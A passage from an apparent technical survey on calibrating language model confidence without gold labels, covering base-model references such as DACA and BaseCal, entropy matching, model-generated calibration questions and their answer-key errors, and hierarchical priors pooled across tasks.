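A second run, outside the registered plan, trained the model on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 for a control with shuffled targets, but accuracy still fell to 49.7%. The model now stated either 5% or 95% confidence for almost every answer, and these answers were right 22% and 77% of the time, respectively. A calibrator could remove the resulting ECE of about 0.18 by replacing the two values with 0.22 and 0.77.

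Neither run tests learning without labels, because both the filter and the targets used gold answers. The study based each target on how many of ten samples were correct, not on how many agreed. This also explains why its "self-consistency" had an AUROC of 0.999 before distillation, since the number of correct samples almost reveals whether another answer to the same question is correct. Targets based on agreement alone would have been 95% for every question on which the model gave the same wrong answer ten times. The second run's low-confidence examples came mostly from the 729 questions where this could have happened.

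## A pre-trained model's confidence as the reference

Agreement and P(True) both come from the model whose confidence is in doubt. An earlier version of the same model offers another reference. A base model has finished pre-training, where it learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, but has not yet gone through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Several methods treat its confidence as a pseudo-label for the tuned model made from it. Their argument runs as follows:

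1. Base models are fairly well calibrated.
2. Later training makes models overconfident.
3. On unlabeled questions, the base model's confidence can therefore stand in for the tuned model's accuracy.

The two premises above are not enough to establish the conclusion. A calibrated base model's confidence matches how often its own answers are right, but the tuned model may give different answers.

### Where base models are calibrated

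The clearest evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU, using the probabilities of the four option letters. (Their ECE covers all four options, not only the chosen one.)

| Model | Base: accuracy, ECE | Tuned: accuracy, ECE |
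|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8%, 0.066 | 69.1%, 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0%, 0.057 | 79.3%, 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7%, 0.043 | 73.0%, 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4%, 0.040 | 83.2%, 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5%, 0.062 | 58.1%, 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0%, 0.103 | 74.5%, 0.245 |

The result depends on which confidence score is used. The same base models had an ECE of 0.17 to 0.52 when prompted to state a percentage, and 0.02 to 0.19 with P(True).

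*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) both tests and explains the calibration of base models on free-text answers. Suppose a base model puts 70% probability on one answer for questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Lowering that probability would reduce the training loss, so pre-training should already have made the correction. Pre-training can do this only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer.

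The idea was tested in over 650 evaluations on two mathematics datasets and two datasets of factual questions. A model's confidence on a question was the share of its 50 sampled answers that had the most common meaning. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters. When base models reasoned step by step on mathematics, they became underconfident, because many samples disagreed with the most common answer even though it was almost always right.

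### What later training changes

*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning led to overconfidence on MMLU regardless of the tuning dataset. Training on preferences seems to harm calibration more. Nakkiran and colleagues found the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Their theory predicts this, because DPO does not reward accurate probabilities.

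However, instruction tuning had an inconsistent effect on calibration in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026), where models assigned voice-assistant requests to one of 60 categories. Whether the base model is the better reference therefore has to be checked for each kind of task.

### Why disagreements distort the temperature

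Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, introduced Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), which fits a temperature for multiple-choice questions. Let pᵢ be the base model's probability for option i, and qᵢ(τ) the tuned model's probability after dividing its logits by τ. DACA chooses the τ that minimizes the average of

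Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ(τ))

over the unlabeled questions on which both models prefer the same option. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. DACA drops every question on which the models disagree.

An invented example shows why. A tuned model answers 100 four-option questions, each time giving its choice a probability of 0.97 and each other option 0.01. The base model's top choice is the same on 70 questions, with a probability of 0.80. On the other 30, its top choice is different, and it gives the tuned model's choice a probability of 0.10. Because the tuned model's probabilities are the same on every question, the best temperature makes its confidence equal to the average probability the base model gives to the tuned model's choices.

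| Questions used in the fit | Base model's average probability | Temperature | Calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.59 | 3.13 | 0.59 |
| The 70 agreements | 0.80 | 1.84 | 0.80 |
| The 30 disagreements | 0.10 | Infinite | 0.25 |

When fitted to the disagreements alone, the temperature has no finite best value, because even a uniform distribution gives the tuned model's choice more than the 0.10 that the base model gives it. Luo and colleagues state this as a general rule for any choice to which the base model gives a probability below 1/k, where k is the number of options. The rule holds here but not always. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best temperature is finite only if the average of the tuned model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, exceeds their plain average. If the tuned model has logits of 5, 4, 0 and 0 and the base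 model strongly prefers the second option, that condition holds and the temperature is finite despite the disagreement.

Dropping the disagreements can leave the tuned model overconfident, because the fitted temperature still applies to them. Suppose the tuned model is right on 56 of the 70 agreements and 15 of the 30 disagreements, for an accuracy of 71%. DACA's confidence of 0.80 is then 9 points too high, and the 0.59 from using all questions is 12 points too low. If the tuned model were right on fewer than 45% of the disagreements, using all questions would come closer.

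Another gap in the argument is that a base model calibrated over all questions may not be calibrated on those where another model agrees with it. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, so accuracy on these questions may exceed the base model's confidence. This would offset part of DACA's overconfidence on disagreements, but the two errors need not be equal.

### DACA against a temperature fitted with labels

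The table gives ECE values, in points, from Luo and colleagues. MedMCQA contains medical entrance-exam questions, and MathQA contains multiple-choice math word problems.

| Dataset and tuned model | Uncalibrated | DACA | Labeled temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen3-8B | 16.4 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| MMLU, Gemma-3-12B | 23.7 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B | 16.2 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3-70B | 19.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
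| MedMCQA, Qwen2.5-72B | 21.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| MathQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 32.8 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| MathQA, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 15.2 | 7.5 | 3.0 |

The MMLU rows cannot show which of the two methods calibrates better. They average the ECE of 57 subjects, each with its own temperature, and the labeled version had only a small validation set per subject. The test set has about 246 questions per subject, so with ten equally full bins and 75% accuracy, even a perfectly calibrated predictor would have a measured ECE of about 7 points.

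The MedMCQA results are stronger evidence, because DACA matched the temperature fitted with labels even though 30% of the dataset was available for fitting. On MathQA, the outcome depended on the model. For Qwen2.5-14B, DACA had a lower ECE but a slightly worse Brier score (0.220 against 0.213).

Later studies found DACA further behind. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports an ECE of 7.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B after DACA, compared with 1.5 after labeled temperature scaling, and 5.1 compared with 2.3 for Qwen2.5-14B. Luo, Lin and colleagues measured 19.8 points after DACA for Yi-1.5-9B on MathQA, and between 13.8 and 21.7 on classifying the sentiment of tweets.

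On MathQA, DACA's average over seven models was 7.8 points. Averaging the tuned model's predictions over different orders of the answer options gave 7.5 and didn't require a base model.

### Putting the disagreements back

DACA drops the questions on which a tuned model and its base disagree, and there are too many of these to ignore. Among the models Luo, Lin and colleagues examined, the median disagreement rate was 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA. When they added disagreements back to the fit a few at a time, ECE fell until about half were included and then rose. This would happen if DACA leaves confidence too high and using every question pushes it too low. In the invented example, keeping 15 of the 30 disagreements gives a confidence of 0.68, closer to the true 0.71 than keeping none or all of them.

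The SupportCal method gives each disagreement a weight between 0 and 1, which is the product of two numbers. The first is the base model's probability for the tuned model's choice, divided by its probability for its own top choice. The second is the average of the same ratio over several other base models. If the base model gives 0.40 to the tuned model's choice and 0.45 to its own, and the other models' ratios average 0.8, the weight is (0.40 / 0.45) × 0.8 = 0.71. If the base model instead gives 0.10 to the tuned model's choice and 0.70 to its own, the weight is 0.11.

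SupportCal lowered average ECE from 6.7 to 5.1 points on MedMCQA and from 7.8 to 5.7 on MathQA. It lowered ECE on the sentiment task only from 16.6 to 15.1, so dropping disagreements cannot have been the main problem there.

Dual-Align, the method in the 2026 follow-up to DACA, reads off the answer each layer would give and finds the layer where the tuned model departs most sharply from its base. On questions with a sharp departure, the method fits the temperature to match how evenly the base model's support for its answer is spread over the remaining layers, rather than the base model's final probabilities. ECE fell to 2.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.4 for Qwen2.5-14B, close to the results obtained with labels.

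### Scoring the answer with the base model

Free-text answers have no fixed list of options to compare. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, therefore replace the confidence score itself. BaseCal-ReEval feeds the question and the tuned model's answer to the base model and takes

confidence = average over the answer's tokens of P_base(token | question, earlier tokens).

The tuned model still writes the answer, and the base model only scores it, in one extra pass. This can change how answers rank by confidence, which a temperature applied to a single score cannot do.

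BaseCal-Proj avoids the extra pass:

1. Feed the same questions and answers to both models and record their final-layer hidden states, the vectors from which a model computes its next-token probabilities.
2. Train a linear map that turns the tuned model's vectors into the base model's, minimizing squared error. This took up to 10,000 questions and no labels.
3. For a new answer, apply the map to the tuned model's vectors, pass the result through the base model's output layer, and average the token probabilities as before.

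Tan, Yang and colleagues tested three tuned models on five datasets, measuring ECE and the Brier score. One of the two BaseCal forms was the best unsupervised method in 29 of the 30 comparisons. The exception was Olmo2-7B on Natural Questions (NQ), where stated confidence had a lower ECE (0.203 against 0.230). The table averages the published ECEs over the three models.

| Dataset | Uncalibrated | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal-Proj | Labeled temperature scaling |
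|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| NQ | 0.483 | 0.264 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.078 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.082 |
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.143 |

Labels helped a great deal on three of the four free-text datasets. In five of the twelve free-text combinations, ReEval's Brier score was above 0.25, the worst score that a constant confidence equal to the true accuracy can get.

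Averaging token probabilities may explain part of this. If the three tokens of a name have probabilities of 0.30, 0.95 and 0.95, the average is 0.73, but the base model gives the whole name a probability of only 0.27. Nakkiran and colleagues' evidence for free-text calibration is about the probability of an answer's meaning, which is a different quantity. Grading may explain another part. A temperature fitted to a grader's labels also adjusts for that grader's false rejections, whereas BaseCal cannot. Human annotators disagreed with only 1% of the grades in an audit of 100, but such audits can miss gaps in the reference answers.

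The labeled result on MMLU looks like a failure of that experiment. For Qwen2.5-7B, labeled temperature scaling reduced ECE only from 0.257 to 0.226. DACA's temperature, fitted to the same training questions without labels, reached 0.070, so a much better temperature existed. This comparison is therefore poor evidence that a base model's confidence is a better reference than labels.

BaseCal-Proj's results also depend on choices that a user without labels could not check. Replacing the linear map with a small nonlinear network lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.139 to 0.050 but raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.039 to 0.153.

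The DACA and BaseCal papers both report that accuracy among answers above a fixed confidence threshold rises after calibration. Lowering an overconfident model's scores usually has this effect because fewer answers pass the threshold. The rise therefore does not show that the calibrated scores are better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Matching the entropy of an earlier model

The reference can also be a model that has already been tuned. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) studied recursive self-training, in which a model answers 3,000 questions, trains on its own answers and repeats this for five rounds. They calibrated the starting model, an already tuned Qwen3, with a temperature fitted to labels. After each round, they used no labels and chose a new temperature that made the model's average entropy over the answer options equal to that of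 the calibrated starting model.

Entropy rises with temperature. If the starting model typically gave 0.70 to one option and 0.10 to each of the other three, and a later model gives 0.97 and 0.01, a temperature of 2.35 restores the original spread. Finding this temperature doesn't require comparing individual answers.

| Model and training answers | ECE with the old temperature | Entropy matching | Refitted with labels |
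|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, its own | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| 1.7B, half from the datasets | 0.192 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| 8B, its own (first seed) | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.084 |
| 8B, its own (second seed) | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.070 |
| 8B, all from the datasets | 0.247 | 0.057 | 0.059 |

Entropy matching helped little where the old temperature still worked. The drop from 0.247 to 0.057 comes from a single run, and the model in that run had been trained on the datasets' reference answers instead of its own answers. The test set had 600 questions, too few to tell whether the difference between 0.057 and 0.059 is due to chance.

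The method assumes that training leaves accuracy about the same. This held in the standard 1.7B runs, where accuracy went from 57.3% to 56.7%. If training had raised accuracy by ten points, restoring the old spread would have left the model underconfident by roughly ten points.

### When the reference is missing, wrong or out of date

Many commercial models have no public base version, but DACA can use a base model from another developer. It needs only the tuned model's option probabilities and a reference model that answers the same questions. Luo and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o on MedMCQA with three small base models from other developers. ECE fell from 21.2 points to 7.0 with Gemma-3-12B, 7.8 with Qwen2.5-7B and 8.0 with Llama-3-8B. BaseCal-Proj can't be used this way, since it needs the tuned model's hidden states.

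The three results follow the order of the base models' own ECEs on MedMCQA (4.4, 7.0 and 9.5 points), so a poorly calibrated reference passes on some of its error. Without labels, nobody can tell how large that error is in a new domain. The problem was severe in DACA's one free-text test, which used P(True) on TruthfulQA. The questions in TruthfulQA invite common misconceptions, which a base model may well have absorbed from its training text. ECE fell for all six tuned models, in one case from 31.0 to 5.2 points. But all six had a Brier score above 0.25 and a log loss above 0.693 afterwards, which is worse than assigning 0.5 to every answer.

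Tuned models are usually also more accurate than their base versions. Luo and colleagues prove that if a tuned model's confidence perfectly matches that of a calibrated base model, the remaining calibration error equals the difference between the two models' accuracies. For the six models in the first table of this section, this error would be 1.5 to 8.7 points. Training on specialist material could widen the difference considerably.

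DACA partly avoids this by fitting the temperature only on examples where the two models agree. BaseCal has no such filter, so if tuning taught the model a fact that its base version lacks, ReEval gives the correct answer low confidence.

Long reasoning raises the opposite problem, because a base model given a derivation that already states the result will assign the final answer a high probability whether or not the derivation is sound. Tan, Yang and colleagues tested BaseCal on short factual answers and multiple-choice questions and left complex reasoning to future work, so it remains untested on the long solutions that current models write.

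## Questions written by a language model as calibration data

When nobody has graded a model's answers to real questions, a base model's confidence can stand in for the grades. Another option is to have a language model write new questions with an answer key, then grade the answers of the model being calibrated against that key. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, generated multiple-choice questions with GPT-4o mini for about half a cent each. At that price, one can produce as many correctness labels as a calibrator needs, but the labels come from questions that no user asked, and the key may be wrong.

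### Where the answer key comes from

| Construction | What supplies the correctness label | How the label goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A document, database or program fixes the answer | Comparison with the source | The source is wrong, or the question has several right answers |
| Another model proposes the answer | Comparison with that model's answer | The other model is wrong |
| The calibrated model writes both question and answer | Agreement with its own earlier answer | The model repeats its mistake |

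*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used the first construction, turning public tables into questions about which country a city is in, when a notable person was born and who won an Olympic event. The answer key doesn't depend on any model's beliefs, but some questions are ambiguous. For example, one question is which country Hungerford is in, and there is a Hungerford in both England and Texas.

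For *MIRROR*, a benchmark of how well models know their own abilities, Wang (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro write 5,000 multiple-choice questions, and kept a question only if at least two of three verifier models picked the same answer. An answer key made this way has false-accept and false-reject rates, just as a grader does.

In the third construction, the label is a form of self-agreement. Huang and colleagues at least started from existing questions. Self-agreement labels hide confident mistakes. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which estimates confidence from a bank of similar past cases, reports that majority-vote labels inflated confidence by 0.13 to 0.25 on questions where the majority was wrong.

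Errors in an answer key can bias a calibrator in either direction, depending on which model wrote the key. Suppose a model answers 88 of 100 questions correctly and the key is wrong on 15. If another model wrote the key and its mistakes are unrelated, only about 75 answers match the key, so the calibrator understates confidence. If the model wrote the key itself, its answers might match all 85 correct entries and 12 of the 15 wrong ones. It would then appear to be right on 97 questions, and the calibrator would overstate confidence.

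### Equal accuracy at equal scores

Even a perfect key is not enough. All three constructions need the premise

P(correct | score, generated question) = P(correct | score, real question).

Fitting a calibrator on generated questions assumes that answers with the same confidence score are equally likely to be correct on generated and real questions. Generated questions can be easier overall without violating this assumption, as long as only the mix of scores changes. The assumption fails when they are easier in a way the score doesn't reflect.

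For example, a language model prompted to write trivia questions may write mostly about well-documented facts, while users ask more often about obscure ones. The figures below are invented.

| Score | Accuracy on well-documented facts | Accuracy on obscure facts | Well-documented share: generated, real | Accuracy on generated questions | Accuracy on real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 95% | 60% | 90%, 40% | 91.5% | 74% |
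| 0.60 | 75% | 30% | 80%, 20% | 66% | 39% |

A calibrator fitted to the generated questions raises confidence scores of 0.90 to 0.915 and scores of 0.60 to 0.66. If half of the real answers have a score of 0.90 and half have 0.60, the calibrator increases ECE on real questions from 0.185 to 0.22, even though its ECE on new generated questions is zero. Weighting the generated questions to resemble the real ones helps only if the weights reflect what makes the real ones harder.

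Yuan, Feng and colleagues compared question difficulty by measuring the average error rate of several models on the hardest part of each benchmark. The rate was 0.752 for MATH, a set of human-written competition problems, and 0.635 for questions generated from a plain prompt. Adding steps to diversify the generated questions and check their answer keys lowered the rate to 0.515. Further steps that pushed the generator toward harder questions raised it to 0.768. The difficulty of generated questions can therefore be adjusted, but matching it to real questions requires knowing how hard those are.

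The full method, BenchMaker, produced benchmarks on which 12 models' accuracies correlated at 0.967 with their accuracies on the human-written MMLU-Pro. This doesn't establish the premise, because the correlation would be perfect even if every model scored 15 points higher on the generated questions. A calibrator fitted to those questions would then give confidences that are far off on the human-written ones.

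### How many keys are wrong

Wang audited 420 items from six MIRROR experiments by hand, with the automatic scores hidden, and reports 42 disagreements.

| Items | Audited | Parsing errors | Ambiguous items | Labeling errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 5,000-question bank | 50 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Tasks with true or flawed premises | 220 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-part agent tasks | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three other experiments | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

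(The published agreement rates imply 43 disagreements, with the extra one in the question bank.)

The audit found one labeling error in 420 items, a rate of 0.24%, but only the 50 items in the first row test the question bank. One error in 50 is a rate of 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 11%, so the answer key could be almost perfect or wrong on a tenth of the questions.

Parsing errors occur when a program misreads a model's response. They don't affect the answer key, and a better parser can fix them without new questions. Until then, each one gives the calibrator a wrong correctness label. Counting both kinds of error, at least 6 of the 50 labels in the first row were wrong.

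Yuan, Feng and colleagues checked 80 BenchMaker questions by hand. Three had wrong answer keys and three had no correct option, a fault rate of 7.5%. Suppose a model errs on 5% of sound questions and rarely picks the keyed answer on faulty ones. About 12 of every 100 answers would then be marked wrong, more than half of them because the question was faulty. Questions with this many faults are therefore a poor basis for calibrating a strong model.

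### Automatic checks can remove the hard questions

A language model can check generated questions, but it is less reliable on difficult ones. Yuan, Feng and colleagues had Qwen-Plus rate problems from MATH on faithfulness, meaning that the question is well defined and its answer key is correct. Qwen-Plus gave harder and longer problems lower ratings, even though the researchers treated every problem as fully faithful.

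The length of the judge's analysis seems to explain this. Once they controlled for it, difficulty and problem length no longer had a significant effect. They suggest that hard problems are longer and need longer analyses, which give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Longer analyses also raised the ratings for relevance to the requested topic, perhaps because they mention more of the topic's vocabulary. GPT-4o mini showed similar biases as a judge.

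They correct for this with a regression that includes the length of the analysis. The regression adjusts each generator's average rating, which is enough to compare generators but not to choose which individual questions to keep.

A filter based on such ratings can break the equal-accuracy premise even if the generated questions satisfied it before filtering. Suppose half the answers with a given score are to easy questions, with 90% accuracy, and half are to hard ones, with 50% accuracy. If the judge wrongly discards 5% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones, accuracy at that score rises from 70% to 73%. MIRROR's rule that two of three verifiers must agree could have a similar effect, because models tend to disagree more on hard questions.

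The same ambiguity affects BenchMaker's results. When Yuan, Feng and colleagues added their two steps for checking answer keys, the error rate on the hardest questions fell from 0.628 to 0.515. They suggest that wrong keys had made the models look worse than they were. The checks may also have lowered the error rate by replacing difficult questions with easier ones.

The judge was not very sensitive either. It flagged five of the 80 hand-checked questions, including only three of the six faulty ones.

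### Models do better on their own questions

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write mathematics and language benchmarks with BenchMaker and then answer all of them. They scored each model by dividing its accuracy by the average accuracy of the seven. On average, this ratio was 0.103 higher on a model's own benchmark than on a human-written one in mathematics, and 0.058 higher in language. If average accuracy is 60%, a difference of 0.103 is about 6 percentage points.

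They then measured three possible causes separately, with o3-mini standing in for human annotators.

| What the model supplied | Increase, mathematics | Increase, language |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The answer key accounts for 67% of the three effects combined in mathematics and 80% in language, so taking the key from a source other than the model that wrote the questions should remove most of that model's advantage on them. The questions may still be easier than real ones, because the ratios do not change when a benchmark is easier for every model.

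In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage in machine translation. The advantage persisted when they asked the models for diverse test inputs, because each model's texts still resembled one another in style.

### Fitting on model-written data and testing on human-written questions

Few experiments test the premise directly, and the closest ones change more than the source of the questions. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fitted temperatures on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses written mostly by an OpenAI model, and tested them on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. The table gives ECE.

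| Model | Uncalibrated | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from the multiple-choice sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The temperature fitted on Alpaca improved calibration for two models and worsened it for the other two. The temperature fitted on the multiple-choice sets was better for all four, though only slightly for OLMo. The failures may come from the change of format, since Alpaca responses are free text rather than option letters.

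*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fits calibrators on a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4. The calibrators are trained to predict each token of those responses, so the target is GPT-4's wording rather than the correctness of an answer. The paper's own method adds a small network that sets a separate temperature for each token. When the model's most likely token differs from GPT-4's, the training loss pushes the model's probabilities toward a uniform distribution.

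The table averages the study's results over two Llama 2 models and one Qwen model. The last column, which is not from the study, gives the Brier score of a constant confidence equal to each model's true accuracy.

| Test set | ECE, uncalibrated | ECE, single temperature | ECE, scaling-binning | ECE, adaptive | Brier score, adaptive | Brier score, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.222 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.089 | 0.209 | 0.248 |
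| TriviaQA | 0.214 | 0.174 | 0.231 | 0.128 | 0.240 | 0.237 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.454 | 0.416 | 0.474 | 0.185 | 0.240 | 0.209 |

A single temperature helped in all nine combinations of model and test set, but usually only slightly. Xie and colleagues point out that only a small share of the tokens in a response carry facts, so the rest dominate the fit. The adaptive method did much better on ECE, but its Brier score was better than the single temperature's only on MMLU.

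They take the improvement as a sign that the method learned something general about uncertainty. However, the results depended on how strongly the loss pushed probabilities toward uniform. On MMLU, ECE for the smaller Llama model was 0.197 at the weakest setting and 0.113 at the strongest. They rejected the strongest setting because it did worse on TriviaQA, so they relied partly on labeled human-written questions to decide how much to lower the model's confidence.

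Jin and colleagues also ran a test that kept the answer format fixed, using free-text answers throughout. They fine-tuned models on PopQA, whose questions come from database entries inserted into templates, and tested them on TriviaQA, whose questions trivia enthusiasts wrote. They measured confidence as the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. Their own method, which trains for higher entropy, lowered mean ECE from 0.085 to 0.067, while all the other methods they tried raised it to 0.10 or more. However, the test covers fine-tuning rather than calibrators fitted to a finished model.

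Studies of internal activations offer indirect evidence. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, from a model's activations after it reads a question, whether it will answer correctly. Probes trained on TriviaQA ranked the table-built questions better than other methods did, but were close to chance on GSM8K. Probes trained on the table-built sets transferred unevenly. The researchers measured only AUROC, not calibration.

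*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) tested a classifier that earlier work had developed on simple true-or-false statements. The classifier did poorly on statements that a language model had generated from TriviaQA, even after training on such statements.

### Synthetic supervision for long answers

A paragraph makes many claims, so it has no single correctness label. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, get around this by asking how well a reader of the paragraph could answer a related question:

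1. Take a question and its answer from TriviaQA.
2. Have a language model turn the question into a request for a paragraph on the topic.
3. Have the model being trained write the paragraph, including statements of confidence.
4. Give the paragraph and the original question to a reader, another model that assigns probabilities to possible answers.
5. Reward the writer with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives the right answer.

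If the paragraph leads the reader to assign the right answer a probability of 5%, the reward is −3.0. If the probability is 30%, the reward is −1.2, so a confidently wrong paragraph earns a lower reward than a hesitant one.

Band and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on summaries of its own sampled paragraphs, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared in the paragraphs. They then trained it with this reward. On TriviaQA, science and biomedical questions, and biographies, the resulting model had lower ECE than versions trained only for factual accuracy, and its answers were at least about as accurate. Some of the gain may come from stating confidence at all, since the versions trained for accuracy did not learn to do so. But training with the reward also improved on the fine-tuned model, which already stated its confidence.

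The language model wrote only the requests in step 2, while the questions and answers came from an existing dataset, TriviaQA. The results therefore show that confidence learned on trivia can carry over to other subjects, but they do not show whether generated question-answer pairs would work as well. The method accepts pairs from any source, so replacing TriviaQA with questions generated from documents would be a natural next test.

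### An experiment that would decide

No published experiment seems to have fitted the same calibrator to generated and human-written questions while keeping everything else fixed. One could run as follows:

1. Collect 2,000 human-written questions in one domain, have people grade a model's answers, and set half aside for testing.
2. Generate 1,000 questions with each of the three constructions, on the same topics and in the same answer format.
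3. Fit Platt scaling to the model's scores on each generated set, on 1,000 human-written questions and on a random 50 of those.
4. Compare Brier scores and ECE on the test questions, with the raw score and a constant at the base rate as baselines.
5. Have people correct the generated keys, then fit and test again.

Any improvement in step 5 measures the harm from wrong answer keys. If the calibrators still do worse than chance would explain, compared with the one fitted to 1,000 human-written questions, the equal-accuracy premise has failed.

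The most important comparison in practice is with a calibrator fitted to 50 human-written questions. If a calibrator fitted to 1,000 generated questions does no better, generated questions are worth using only where nobody can grade answers to even 50 human-written ones.

Taking the slope from the generated questions and the intercept from the 50 real ones might work better than using either set alone. In the example with well-documented and obscure facts, lowering the calibrator's log-odds by 1.22 would change its outputs from 91.5% to 76% and from 66% to 36%. Both new outputs are within 3 points of the true accuracies, although 50 labels would give only a rough estimate of the shift.

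## Calibrators learned from other tasks

Graded answers from older tasks can establish a calibrator's general shape before anyone grades answers to new questions. Suppose a team has fitted a temperature for the same model on each of twenty tasks, from trivia to contract law, and all twenty values lie between 1.5 and 2.5. For the next task, 2.0 is a better first guess than 1. If fitting to ten new labels then gives a temperature of 6, the result is more likely to reflect noise than a real difference. The old temperatures form a prior, a description of which values are plausible before any new labels arrive.

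Old labels can be used in three ways, which differ in what they need from the new task.

| Approach | Needed from the new task | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled calibrator for all tasks | Nothing | The new task needs the same correction as the old ones on average |
| A prior updated with new labels | A few labeled answers | The new task's correction is about as unusual as the old ones' were |
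| A network that predicts the calibrator | Unlabeled questions | The questions reveal which correction the task needs |

### Opposite errors in a pool

A pooled calibrator can look perfectly calibrated across all tasks together and still be wrong for each one. In *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) give an example in which answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 65% of the time in one group of questions and 95% in another. Accuracy across both groups is 80%, so a pooled calibrator leaves the confidence at 0.8, which is 15 points off for someone who asks only one kind of question.

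Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, looked for such cancellation in real models. They illustrate it with a model that is overconfident in mathematics and underconfident in history. In their measurements, five MMLU subjects combined had an ECE of 0.02, but each subject alone had a higher ECE, up to about 0.07 for virology. For LLaMA-65B, the ECE over all 57 subjects combined was lower than that of most single subjects.

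Sampling noise accounts for some of this, since even a perfectly calibrated predictor would have a measured ECE of about 0.07 on a typical MMLU subject. Li and colleagues report the same pattern with larger samples on XNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Khan and Misri's results for Laya are clearer evidence, because Laya was overconfident on one type of question and underconfident on another.

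### Ten labels and a prior

Manggala and colleagues fit a curve for every group at once, using hierarchical logistic regression:

log-odds of being correct = (b + u) + (c + v) × score.

All groups share the intercept b and the slope c. Each group also has its own departures from them, u and v, which the fit pulls towards zero. With this partial pooling, a group with thousands of labels gets nearly its own curve, and a group with none gets the shared one. The groups here are clusters of question-answer pairs with similar embeddings from DistilBERT, a small language model.

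*PEBS* (2026), which applies partial pooling to the people who rate training data for reward models, gives the classical formula for the strength of the pull:

weight on a group's own estimate = between-group variance / (between-group variance + sampling variance).

The rest of the weight goes to the pooled estimate. Suppose the shared curve gives an answer with a score of 0.8 an 80% chance of being correct, a log-odds of 1.39. A new group has ten labeled answers with that score, and five are correct.

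1. The group's own estimate is 50%, a log-odds of 0. Its sampling variance is 1 / (10 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40.
2. If groups typically differ from the shared curve by 0.5 in log-odds, the between-group variance is 0.25.
3. The weight on the group's own estimate is 0.25 / 0.65 = 0.38.
4. The combined log-odds is 0.62 × 1.39, or about 0.85, which gives a confidence of 70%.

With a hundred labelled answers, half of them correct, the same calculation gives 55%. If all ten labelled answers had been correct, the group's own log-odds would be infinite and the formula would fail. Fitting the ten labels and the prior together still works, and gives 85% instead of 100%.

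We can also express the prior as a number of labels. Its variance of 0.25 equals the sampling variance from 16 labels at 50% accuracy, 25 at 80% or 84 at 95%. The prior is therefore equivalent to the most labels when the model is usually right, which is also when a small sample contains the fewest errors.

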